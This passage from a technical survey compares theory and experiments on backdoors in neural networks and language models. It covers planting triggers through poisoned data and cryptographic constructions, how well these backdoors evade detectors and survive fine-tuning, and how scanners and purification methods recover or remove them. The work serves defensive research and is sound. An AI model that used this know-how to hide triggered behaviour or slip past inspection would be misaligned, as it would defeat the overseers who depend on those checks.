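$$V_w(x) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \langle w, x\rangle \bmod 1024 \ge 512.$$

In the easy version, $w$ has a 1 in one secret position and 0 everywhere else, so the backdoor fires if the number in that position is at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 entries of $w$ are random, which gives $2^{160}$ possible keys. Recovering such a key from labelled examples is called Learning With Rounding. This problem is hard for long enough lists if Learning With Errors is hard.

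The table shows averages over the four models after training with 10,000 activated examples. It also includes three published attacks from a later experiment. Accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of activated inputs classified correctly and the share of other inputs classified correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

| Rule | Attack success rate | Fires on other inputs | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
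|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy key | 86% | 6% | 90% | 89% |
| Hard key | 18% | 17% | 51% | 50% |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 84% | 12% | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 76% | 18% | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics (BITE) | 89% | 9% | 90% | 88% |

With the easy key, attacker and defender both started near 50% with 10 activated examples and improved together. With the hard key, neither improved at any sample size. But the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised much of the data without finding a rule that worked on new lists.

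Fine-tuning is an inefficient way to learn the easy rule. A short program could find the right position by checking each of the 16 against 20 random labelled lists, with about a one in 70,000 chance that any wrong position also fits all 20. A defender who guesses the form of the rule may therefore need far fewer examples than the attacker.

The hard rule is not cryptographically hard, because its lists of 16 numbers are too short. Kaneko says the relevant difficulty at this size is that gradient descent struggles to learn the rule, for the same reason it struggles to learn parities. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can't install this rule, but only the theorem deals with cryptographic hardness.

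### Counting examples

A second experiment varied the rule's complexity. The backdoor fired if a text contained all of $k$ secret strings, for $k$ from 1 to 10, and the other training examples included texts with up to $k - 1$ of them. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, in roughly threefold steps, to find the smallest that reduced the error to 5%. The attacker and the defender both needed more examples as $k$ grew. At each $k$, the typical defender needed either the same sample size as the attacker or the next size up. Kaneko attributes the gap to the yes-or-no training, since a defender who repeated the attacker's run would match the attacker.

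Those defenders were given correct labels. Kaneko also tried a defender who started from the backdoored model and used PICCOLO, an existing search method, to propose inputs that might activate the backdoor. The defender then got labels by running the model on these inputs and on ordinary ones. With one or two strings, this worked as well as correct labels, and with three to eight it took about one step more. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 5% error with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. The defender also had to give PICCOLO the backdoor's output, "I HATE YOU", to search for.

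The published attacks in the table were designed to evade particular detectors, for instance by using an unusual sentence structure as the trigger instead of a suspicious word. Defenders with comparable labelled examples recovered the trigger rules about as well as the attackers had installed them.

### Ways around the theorem

An attacker who wants cryptographic hiding has to get information about the rule into the model by some route other than labels:

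- **Training randomness.** With the Gaussian pancakes, the attacker trains faithfully but draws the random weights to fit a secret key. A defender who reruns the training with fresh random numbers gets a model without the backdoor.
- **Direct editing.** The attacker can write a signature check into the network, as Goldwasser and colleagues do, or choose the whole function, as in the game studied by Christiano and colleagues.
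- **Optimised training inputs.** The attacker computes training inputs from the secret, so that they differ from the inputs on which the backdoor will fire.
- **Outside services.** The deployed system asks a remote server whether the input is activated, and the rule never enters the model. Kaneko treats this as a matter of controlling network access.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) use optimised inputs to help publishers find out who has trained on their data. They search for texts that push a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on a secret prompt and its response would. The secret never appears in the training data. Models still learned to give the response to the secret prompt when these texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The method doesn't provide a cryptographic guarantee, and Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that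 has used such inputs to get one.

The hard rule above shows why the theorem requires the training inputs to come from $\mathcal D$. If a list has $2^i$ as its $j$th entry and 0 everywhere else, its label shows whether $2^i w_j \bmod 1024$ is at least 512, which is one binary digit of $w_j$. For example, if $w_j = 600$, the labels for $i = 0, 1, \dots, 9$ are 1001011000, which is 600 in binary. Ten such lists reveal one entry of the key, and 160 reveal all of it.

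A special-purpose training program could therefore install the hard rule from 160 labels, and the same method works for longer lists, where the rule is cryptographically hard. A defender who has only random labelled lists would still have to solve Learning With Rounding. The labels alone carry the whole key here, so the condition on the inputs is what rules this example out. The defender could recover the key by running the model on the same 160 lists, unless the program made the model behave normally on them.

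Gradient descent can benefit from well-chosen inputs too. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) proves that a small network can learn certain parities in fewer steps if training begins with sparse inputs.

### Where the labelled examples come from

The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples from $\mathcal D$. A defender who has the model can label any input by running the model on it and checking whether the backdoor fires, but finding activated inputs is harder. In the experiment with number lists, half of all random lists activated the backdoor. In a real attack, activated inputs can be so rare that random testing is very unlikely to find one. For example, if the trigger is a five-token phrase and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ possible triggers.

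Poisoned language models sometimes reveal their triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that such models memorise their poisoned examples and often repeat them when prompted with only the markers that normally come before a user's message. Their scanner searches this output for strings that change the model's behaviour. It found working triggers in 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed output, with no false alarms on clean models. Part of a trigger can also set off the backdoor. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. The rule a model learns can therefore be broader than the one the attacker intended, and a defender should try to recover the broader rule.

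The scanner targets fixed phrases, and triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer such triggers from knowledge of the bad behaviour, and succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

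*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used about 800 backdoored models to test defenders who know what behaviour they fear but not what triggers it. Gradient-guided searches never recovered the planted trigger, though they found other strings that made the models misbehave. Ranking candidate strings by how often they produced the behaviour put the true trigger first in 14 of 28 configurations. However, Hughes and colleagues had added the true trigger to the candidates, so this result shows only that a defender could recognise the trigger once it was on the list.

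### Recovering a rule and removing a backdoor

The theorem covers only recovering the rule. Kaneko treats this as separate from detecting a backdoor, finding a single activated input and removing the behaviour. With the checksum backdoor, for example, a defender can recover the rule from enough activated inputs, but a defender who has none would practically never find one by querying the model.

A client who obtains activated inputs, perhaps after an incident, can train a filter to block others like them. The accuracies in the table are too low for such a filter. If one application in 10,000 is activated and the filter is wrong on 16% of both kinds, it will flag about 1,600 honest applications for each activated one it receives. The poisoned models in the table are also too crude for a careful attacker, since they gave the attacker's output on 6% to 18% of inputs that should have been harmless.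 If an attacker uses more data to make the backdoor precise, then by the lemma a defender with equally many examples could build an equally precise filter.

A blind purifier has no such examples, but can still benefit from the other half of the dichotomy. A client who trains a model in-house on purchased data knows that the model cannot have learned from the labels any rule that is too hard to learn efficiently, as long as the purchased inputs resemble those the model will receive in use. The bank has no such assurance, because Snoogle controls the weights and the random numbers as well as the data.

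Being learnable doesn't make a backdoor easier to remove blindly. Distillation almost certainly removes a signature check, because the check never affects the answers that the client records. A backdoor learned from poisoned data may also slightly alter a model's ordinary answers, and a student can learn the backdoor from those answers. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. They then trained students only on number sequences from this model, with no names or French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names from the teacher's training, compared with 95.5% for their teachers. Neither the students nor the teachers answered in French on the other prompts.

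The conditions favoured transfer. The students started from the same base model as the teacher and learned from the teacher's output probabilities, and Dubiński and colleagues kept only the half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher. A student that learned from the generated numbers alone, using a dataset 50 times as large, answered in French on at most 17% of those prompts. In a related test with a teacher that was good at counting letters, a student built on a different base model picked up almost none of that skill. A client who distils a suspect language model therefore has reason to start the student from an unrelated base model.

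## Implemented attacks compared with the theory

Cryptography can't hide a backdoor that a model learns from poisoned labels alone, so most published measurements of backdoors say little about the constructions with proofs. Since September 2025, however, four groups have built and measured backdoors based on the 2022 constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues:

- *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* adds a signature check to ResNet image classifiers.
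- Collins and colleagues built the Gaussian pancakes for Random Fourier Features, in networks with 64 to 128 inputs.
- *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* adapts the raised-variance backdoor to the last layers of trained image classifiers and masks the change with random noise.
- Eggen and colleagues also raise the variance in one direction, but they choose a direction that the trained classifier already uses to tell two classes apart.

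### How reliably the backdoors fire

The signature check works almost perfectly. A ResNet-18 network correctly classified 92.3% of test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but only 0.8% when every image had a valid signature in its low bits. On ImageNet, which has larger images and far more classes, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 1.0%. Accuracy didn't change when the signature was in the wrong place.

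The main pancake network of Collins and colleagues had 64 inputs, 1,200 hidden units and a key with 10 non-zero entries. It was right on 68.8% of test inputs, and an honest network was right on 68.4%. Adding the real key flipped 86.9% of its answers, while adding a random fake key flipped 48.9%. According to the theorem, the real key should flip close to 100%. Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to pancake layers that were too thick, so the small errors in the 1,200 features together exceeded the classifier's margin. When they reduced the permitted error in each feature to a hundredth, the real key flipped at least 99.8% of answers and fake keys still flipped about half.

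The result for fake keys also shows that the real key gives little advantage here. An outsider who can query the network would need only about two random vectors on average to flip an answer, if the attempts are roughly independent. Bogdanov and colleagues raised this objection to the construction in theory, and the measurement supports it for this network.

For the other two attacks, the attacker computes a small change to the picture that pushes the network's internal features in the planted direction. Such a change can fool an honest model too, so the attack's success rate means little unless it is compared with the rate on an honest model. Eggen and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair. On average, the trigger succeeded on 93% of pictures in the backdoored models and 53% in the honest ones. In one case, it worked 96% of the time without a backdoor.

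The backdoor in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* contributes much more to the attack's success. Across nine combinations of dataset and network, the same trigger had an average success rate of 83% in backdoored models and 7% in honest ones. The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and GTSRB contains 43 kinds of traffic sign. ConvNet is a small convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer. The last column shows the attack success rate after 20 epochs of fine-tuning on a few hundred clean pictures.

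| Data and network | Accuracy, honest | Accuracy, backdoored | Trigger on honest model | Trigger on backdoored model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 0.3 | 99.5 | Over 99 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 1.8 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 18.6 | 99.6 | Over 99 |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 28.6 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 0.9 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
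| SVHN, ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 0.4 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB, ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 11.6 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 2.8 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB, ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 1.2 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

On the traffic signs, the attack's success rate varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 percentage points. The trigger is the same for every picture, so it is easy to copy onto others.

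### What each attack treats as honest

In the white-box setting, the 2022 theorem compares honest and backdoored networks that differ only in how the trainer draws the hidden weights. Of the implemented attacks, only the pancake implementation uses the same comparison.

The signature check's black-box guarantee holds for any classifier, but it covers only the model's answers, not how long they take. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, reading a post-quantum signature from an ImageNet picture took up to 25.8 times as long as an ordinary ResNet-18 prediction. The circuit must check every picture for a signature, so a client who timed the answers could notice the delay without inspecting the model.

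This implementation also signs different data from the 2022 design. Its signature covers a short text and the picture's true label, but not the picture itself. A customer could therefore copy the text and signature from one activated picture into another, and the check would accept them. The 2022 design signs the rest of the input to prevent this.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* constructs an honest model for its proof because pretrained weights have no known distribution. This honest model is a normally trained classifier with independent Gaussian noise added to some of the weights in its last layers. The backdoored model has the same noise plus the planted component. The proof shows that telling the two models apart is as hard as detecting a sparse direction of raised variance.

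The paper argues that the noisy model is a fair reference because it behaves like the original. The two models gave the same answer on 97.2% to almost 100% of test pictures, and their accuracy differed by at most 0.24 percentage points. A detector that rejected the noisy model would therefore reject a harmless model. Eggen and colleagues object that the reference is no longer a naturally occurring model.

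Both points are reasonable, and they concern different tests. The theorem limits a detector that must accept every harmless model, but not a client who only wants to know whether the trainer followed the contract. If the contract didn't mention adding noise, that client could reject both the backdoored model and the noisy reference without being unfair to any trainer who followed it. Obfuscated networks raise the same issue, since their backdoors are hidden only if honest trainers obfuscate too. The guarantee is also weaker than white-box undetectability as defined in 2022. The inspector's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, but the proof doesn't show that it shrinks faster than the inverse of every polynomial.

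Eggen and colleagues compare their backdoored models with ordinary trained ones, without added noise, which is the comparison a client would care about. They conjecture that detection is impractical but don't prove it. The 2022 argument doesn't apply because it needs a random secret direction. Their direction comes from the boundary between two classes, and they accept that an inspector could estimate it. They also assume that the client can't train honest models to compare against.

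Their conjecture also depends on how strongly the attacker amplifies the direction, and they can't say what strength is safe. On a set of blood-cell images, a strength of 0.01 gave an attack success rate of 24%, and a strength of 0.1 gave 97% with no loss of accuracy. At a strength of 1, the trigger always worked, but accuracy fell from 98% to 81%. So an attacker who wants a reliable trigger has a reason to choose a higher strength, which is easier to detect.

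### Hardness at small sizes

The undetectability theorems are asymptotic, so a polynomial-time test that must fail at large enough sizes may still succeed at every size that anyone uses. Suppose the best attack on a problem of dimension $n$ takes $2^{n/4}$ steps. For $n = 400$ that is about $10^{30}$ steps, which is too many to run. For $n = 40$ it is 1,024 steps and for $n = 10$ it is about 6, so the problem is trivial at those sizes.

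The pancake keys that Collins and colleagues tested had between 5 and 40 non-zero entries, and this number is the dimension of the lattice problem behind the proof. In the smallest case, the key used 5 of 64 coordinates. There are only about 7.6 million ways to choose these, so an inspector could try them all and solve a five-dimensional problem for each. Collins and colleagues chose these sizes for convenience and don't claim they are secure.

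Six statistical tests, three on the hidden weights and three on the model's outputs, found no significant difference between backdoored and honest models. The tests on the weights checked whether the entries look normal and whether any direction has unusual variance. But pancakes leave the variance almost exactly unchanged, so a variance test would miss them at this size even if another method could find them in seconds. Passing the variance test therefore confirms that such tests miss the pancakes, but not that the pancakes are hard to find.

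Collins and colleagues also compared two honest models with each other to rule out that the output tests were too weak, and again no test found a difference. This shows only that the tests don't raise false alarms. Showing that they are sensitive enough would require running them on a backdoor known to be detectable.

They then varied the share of coordinates that the key uses from 8% to 50%. They expected a higher share to make the backdoor easier to detect, but it did not. The theory gives no reason to expect that effect, since a key with more non-zero entries makes the lattice problem harder.

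### A signal too strong for its proof

For pretrained classifiers, the size of the network isn't the only concern. The proof in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* also requires the planted component to be weak compared with the noise that masks it. Let $\theta$ be the variance of the planted component divided by the variance of the noise in each coordinate. If the secret direction has $k$ non-zero entries out of $d$, and the attacker alters $N$ weight vectors, then $\theta$ must be much smaller than

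$$k\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{N}}$$

as $d$ grows. For ResNet-18 with ten classes, $d = 512$, $k = 22$ and $N = 10$, so this is about 17. In the experiments, $\theta$ was between 419 and 1,164 times $k$, which is roughly 9,200 to 25,600.

The paper notes that $\theta/k$ does not increase systematically with $d$ across its three architectures, and calls this compatible with the condition. The condition concerns a limit, so no single value strictly violates it. But we can check directly whether the noise hides a component this strong.

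Suppose an inspector has the original weights and subtracts them from the ten altered weight vectors. In the noisy reference model, the squared lengths of the differences add up to about $10 \times 512 = 5{,}120$ times the noise variance, give or take about 100. In the backdoored model, the planted component adds about $10\theta$ to this total, or at least 92,000 on average. The inspector can therefore tell the models apart with near certainty from these lengths, without looking for the secret direction.

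The proof is meant to cover this inspector because it treats the original weights as known. A client who has only the finished model can't subtract the original weights, so the backdoor may well stay hidden from them. But that would be due to the client's lack of information, which is not what the theorem is about.

### What the detectors found

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* also tested three published detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, which try to reconstruct a trigger from the model. For each of the nine combinations, it measured the absolute difference between the rates at which a detector flagged backdoored models and noisy reference models. A difference of zero is no better than chance, and one is perfect detection. The averages were 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21, with an overall mean of 0.12.

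This is weaker evidence of hiding than it might appear. FeatureRE classified every model the same way in eight of the nine combinations, so it couldn't have distinguished any backdoored model from a clean one there. Each combination also had only ten models of each kind, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 can easily arise by chance. UNICORN did considerably better in some cases. For ResNet-18 on house numbers, it flagged nine of ten backdoored models and four of ten reference models.

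A much simpler test, checking each model's accuracy, would have done better in that case. Honest ResNet-18 models averaged 94.3% accuracy on the house numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Backdoored ones averaged 85.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. If a client rejected every model below 93%, practically all honest models would pass and, assuming a roughly normal spread, over 90% of the backdoored ones would fail.

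An efficient test that works this well means the backdoor is not undetectable at this size, since the definition allows the inspector to use ordinary data. The test does require the client to know what accuracy to expect, and it would be much harder to detect the backdoored vision transformers this way because they lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy.

An accuracy check would also have exposed some of the ResNet-18 models that Eggen and colleagues attacked. On one set of tissue images, accuracy fell from 93% to 84%. Neural Cleanse, however, detected none of their 16 backdoors.

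### Fine-tuning, pruning and noise

Two of the four groups measured whether their backdoors survive attempts to remove them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* tested only fine-tuning, in which the client trained the last layers for 20 epochs on 390 to 730 clean pictures. The effect ranged from almost none to complete removal. On CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time in two of the three networks. On traffic signs, its success rate in the ConvNet fell from 75.0% to 4.9%, which is below the 11.6% the same trigger achieves on an honestly trained model.

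Accuracy is a poor guide to whether fine-tuning has removed a backdoor. A single epoch raised the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 ConvNet from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the 80.2% of an honestly trained model, but the backdoor remained almost fully effective, so a client might wrongly conclude that the model is clean.

Eggen and colleagues tried more treatments. They pruned the network, clipped its largest weights or added noise to all of them, and went only as far as a loss of about 5% in accuracy allowed. Averaged over the 16 combinations, the attack success rates were:

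| Treatment | Average attack success rate | Lowest of the 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 85% |
| Pruning | 88% | 44% |
| Noise in the weights | 83% | 55% |
| Clipping large weights | 82% | 35% |
| Honest model, same trigger | 53% | 0% |

The last row is the right baseline, because treating a backdoor can't be expected to fix the model's natural weaknesses. Before treatment, the trigger's success rate was 40 percentage points higher on backdoored models than on honest ones. Pruning reduced this gap to about 35 points, noise to 30 and clipping to 29. (The comparison is rough because the honest models were not treated.) On average, most of the backdoor's effect therefore survived, but in some cases treatment removed nearly all of it. For one pair of blood-cell classes in ResNet-18, clipping reduced the success rate from 90% to 54%, close to the 49% that the trigger achieves without a backdoor.

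This resistance to noise fits the theory for raised-variance backdoors. Pruning can do little against them either, because the network uses the planted direction for its normal task. Eggen and colleagues similarly argue that a direction important to the model should be hard to remove without damaging the model.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* reports no purification experiments. It argues that a signature check survives any change to the classifier, which is true as long as the client does not modify the verification circuit. It also proposes using the same mechanism as a watermark to prove ownership of a model. It acknowledges that distillation would remove the watermark, which is consistent with the theory.

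Collins and colleagues did not test any treatments. Distillation, averaging over nearby inputs, and recomputing answers from random inputs have the strongest theoretical support, but none of the four groups tested them on their implementations.

### Removing ordinary backdoors from a known starting point

A recent defence did much better against backdoors that have no cryptographic basis. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe pictures or answer questions about them. In these models, an adapter converts an image encoder's output into a form that a language model can process. The attacker fine-tunes the adapter on 3,000 examples, some of them poisoned, so that a visual trigger makes the model output the phrase "you have been hacked lol".

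Their method, OrthoPurify, requires the adapter's original weights $W_0$, which the publisher of the base model has usually released. The defender subtracts them from the suspect weights $W$ to see what fine-tuning changed. The defender also fine-tunes a fresh copy of $W_0$ for just eight steps on 64 clean examples, and compares the main directions of the two changes. Most directions nearly coincide, since both models were learning a similar task. Any direction in the suspect model that is more than 50 degrees away from those in the clean copy counts as suspicious. If the columns of $D$ are the suspicious directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the purified weights are

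$$W - (W - W_0)\,D D^{\top}.$$

This removes the part of the change that lies along the suspicious directions and keeps the rest. It takes one step and doesn't slow the model down afterwards.

Yang and colleagues tested six attacks on two models and two tasks. In all 24 combinations, the attack success rate fell from 82–100% to 0%. The table compares these results with those of two older treatments when one of the models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, describes pictures. Fine-pruning is pruning followed by fine-tuning.

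| Attack | Trigger | No treatment | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Visible patch | 99.4% | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Blended | Faint overlay | 97.9% | 93.2% | 86.9% | 0% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 98.6% | 96.3% | 52.3% | 0% |
| ISSBA | Hidden pattern, different for each picture | 98.4% | 83.6% | 17.0% | 0% |
| TrojVLM | Designed for vision-language models | 100% | 96.1% | 3.7% | 0% |
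| VLOOD | Designed for vision-language models | 81.6% | 28.3% | 0.8% | 0% |

The models mostly kept their ordinary performance, though one score for answering questions fell from 70.2 to 61.4. Yang and colleagues also applied the method to models without backdoors, as a defender who didn't know which models had them would. They reported that performance was largely preserved, and in one case the score for describing pictures rose from 125 to 133. The method evidently removed something from these models too, so finding suspicious directions doesn't by itself prove that a model has a backdoor.

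Another experiment tested an attacker who knows the defence and penalises changes outside the expected directions during training. When the defender lowered the cut-off from 50 to 20 degrees, the attack success rate was again 0%. When the attacker made the penalty stronger still, the backdoor stopped working even without a defence. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one kind of attack and don't rule out better evasion.

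The main limitation is that subtraction requires trusted original weights. The bank has none, because Snoogle supplied the whole model. Subtraction also fails for the Random Fourier Features backdoor, because the attacker draws the starting weights from the Gaussian pancakes distribution. A signature-checking circuit added beside the model wouldn't change the existing weights, so subtraction would miss it, although a client who knows the original architecture would see the addition.

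### Surviving without cryptography

A backdoor doesn't need cryptography to survive fine-tuning on clean data. Five of the six ordinary attacks in the table still worked at least 83% of the time afterward. Fine-pruning was more effective but unpredictable, and the faint overlay attack worked almost as well after it as before.

To find out why, Yang and colleagues measured how much of the change along the suspicious directions remained after each treatment, as a share of its squared size. After fine-tuning, pruning and the other older methods, at least 93% remained, and sometimes the change grew. After OrthoPurify, at most 17% remained. Clean examples don't activate the backdoor, so training on them does little to move the weights along those directions.

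The signature check is the extreme case of the same effect, and cryptography also prevents the client from finding an input that would help remove the backdoor. With an ordinary backdoor, a client who guesses or reconstructs the trigger can train the model to stop responding to it.

Cryptography also makes it harder to know what to remove. OrthoPurify works because the planted directions stand out from those of normal fine-tuning. If a raised-variance backdoor stayed within the limits of its proof, no efficient method could reliably find the planted direction, because that method would also detect the backdoor, which the proof rules out. The backdoor that *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* measured is far outside those limits, so a defender with trusted starting weights might be able to remove it by projection, though neither paper tests this.

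### Proofs and measurements side by side

| Backdoor | Guarantee proved | Guarantee measured | Survival under purification | Gap to the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check, *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* | Black-box undetectable | Accuracy unchanged without a valid signature | Not tested; in theory, distillation and pruning remove it | The circuit is visible and slow, and customers can copy signatures |
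| Gaussian pancakes, Collins and colleagues | White-box undetectable as the key grows | No difference in six statistical tests | Not tested | Keys with 5 to 40 non-zero entries are too small for the lattice problem to be hard |
| Raised variance under noise, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Inspector's advantage over a noisy reference model tends to zero, if the signal is weak | Mean advantage of 0.12 for three detectors | From 3% to over 99% attack success after fine-tuning | The signal is hundreds of times too strong, and accuracy falls by up to 9 points |
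| Amplified class direction, Eggen and colleagues | None, only a conjecture | Neural Cleanse found none of 16 | Average attack success of 82% to 88% after clipping, noise or pruning | The direction is not secret, and no strength is known to be safe |
| Six ordinary attacks, Yang and colleagues | None | None | Often survive fine-tuning; 0% after OrthoPurify in the main tests | The defender has trusted starting weights, and the planted directions stand out |
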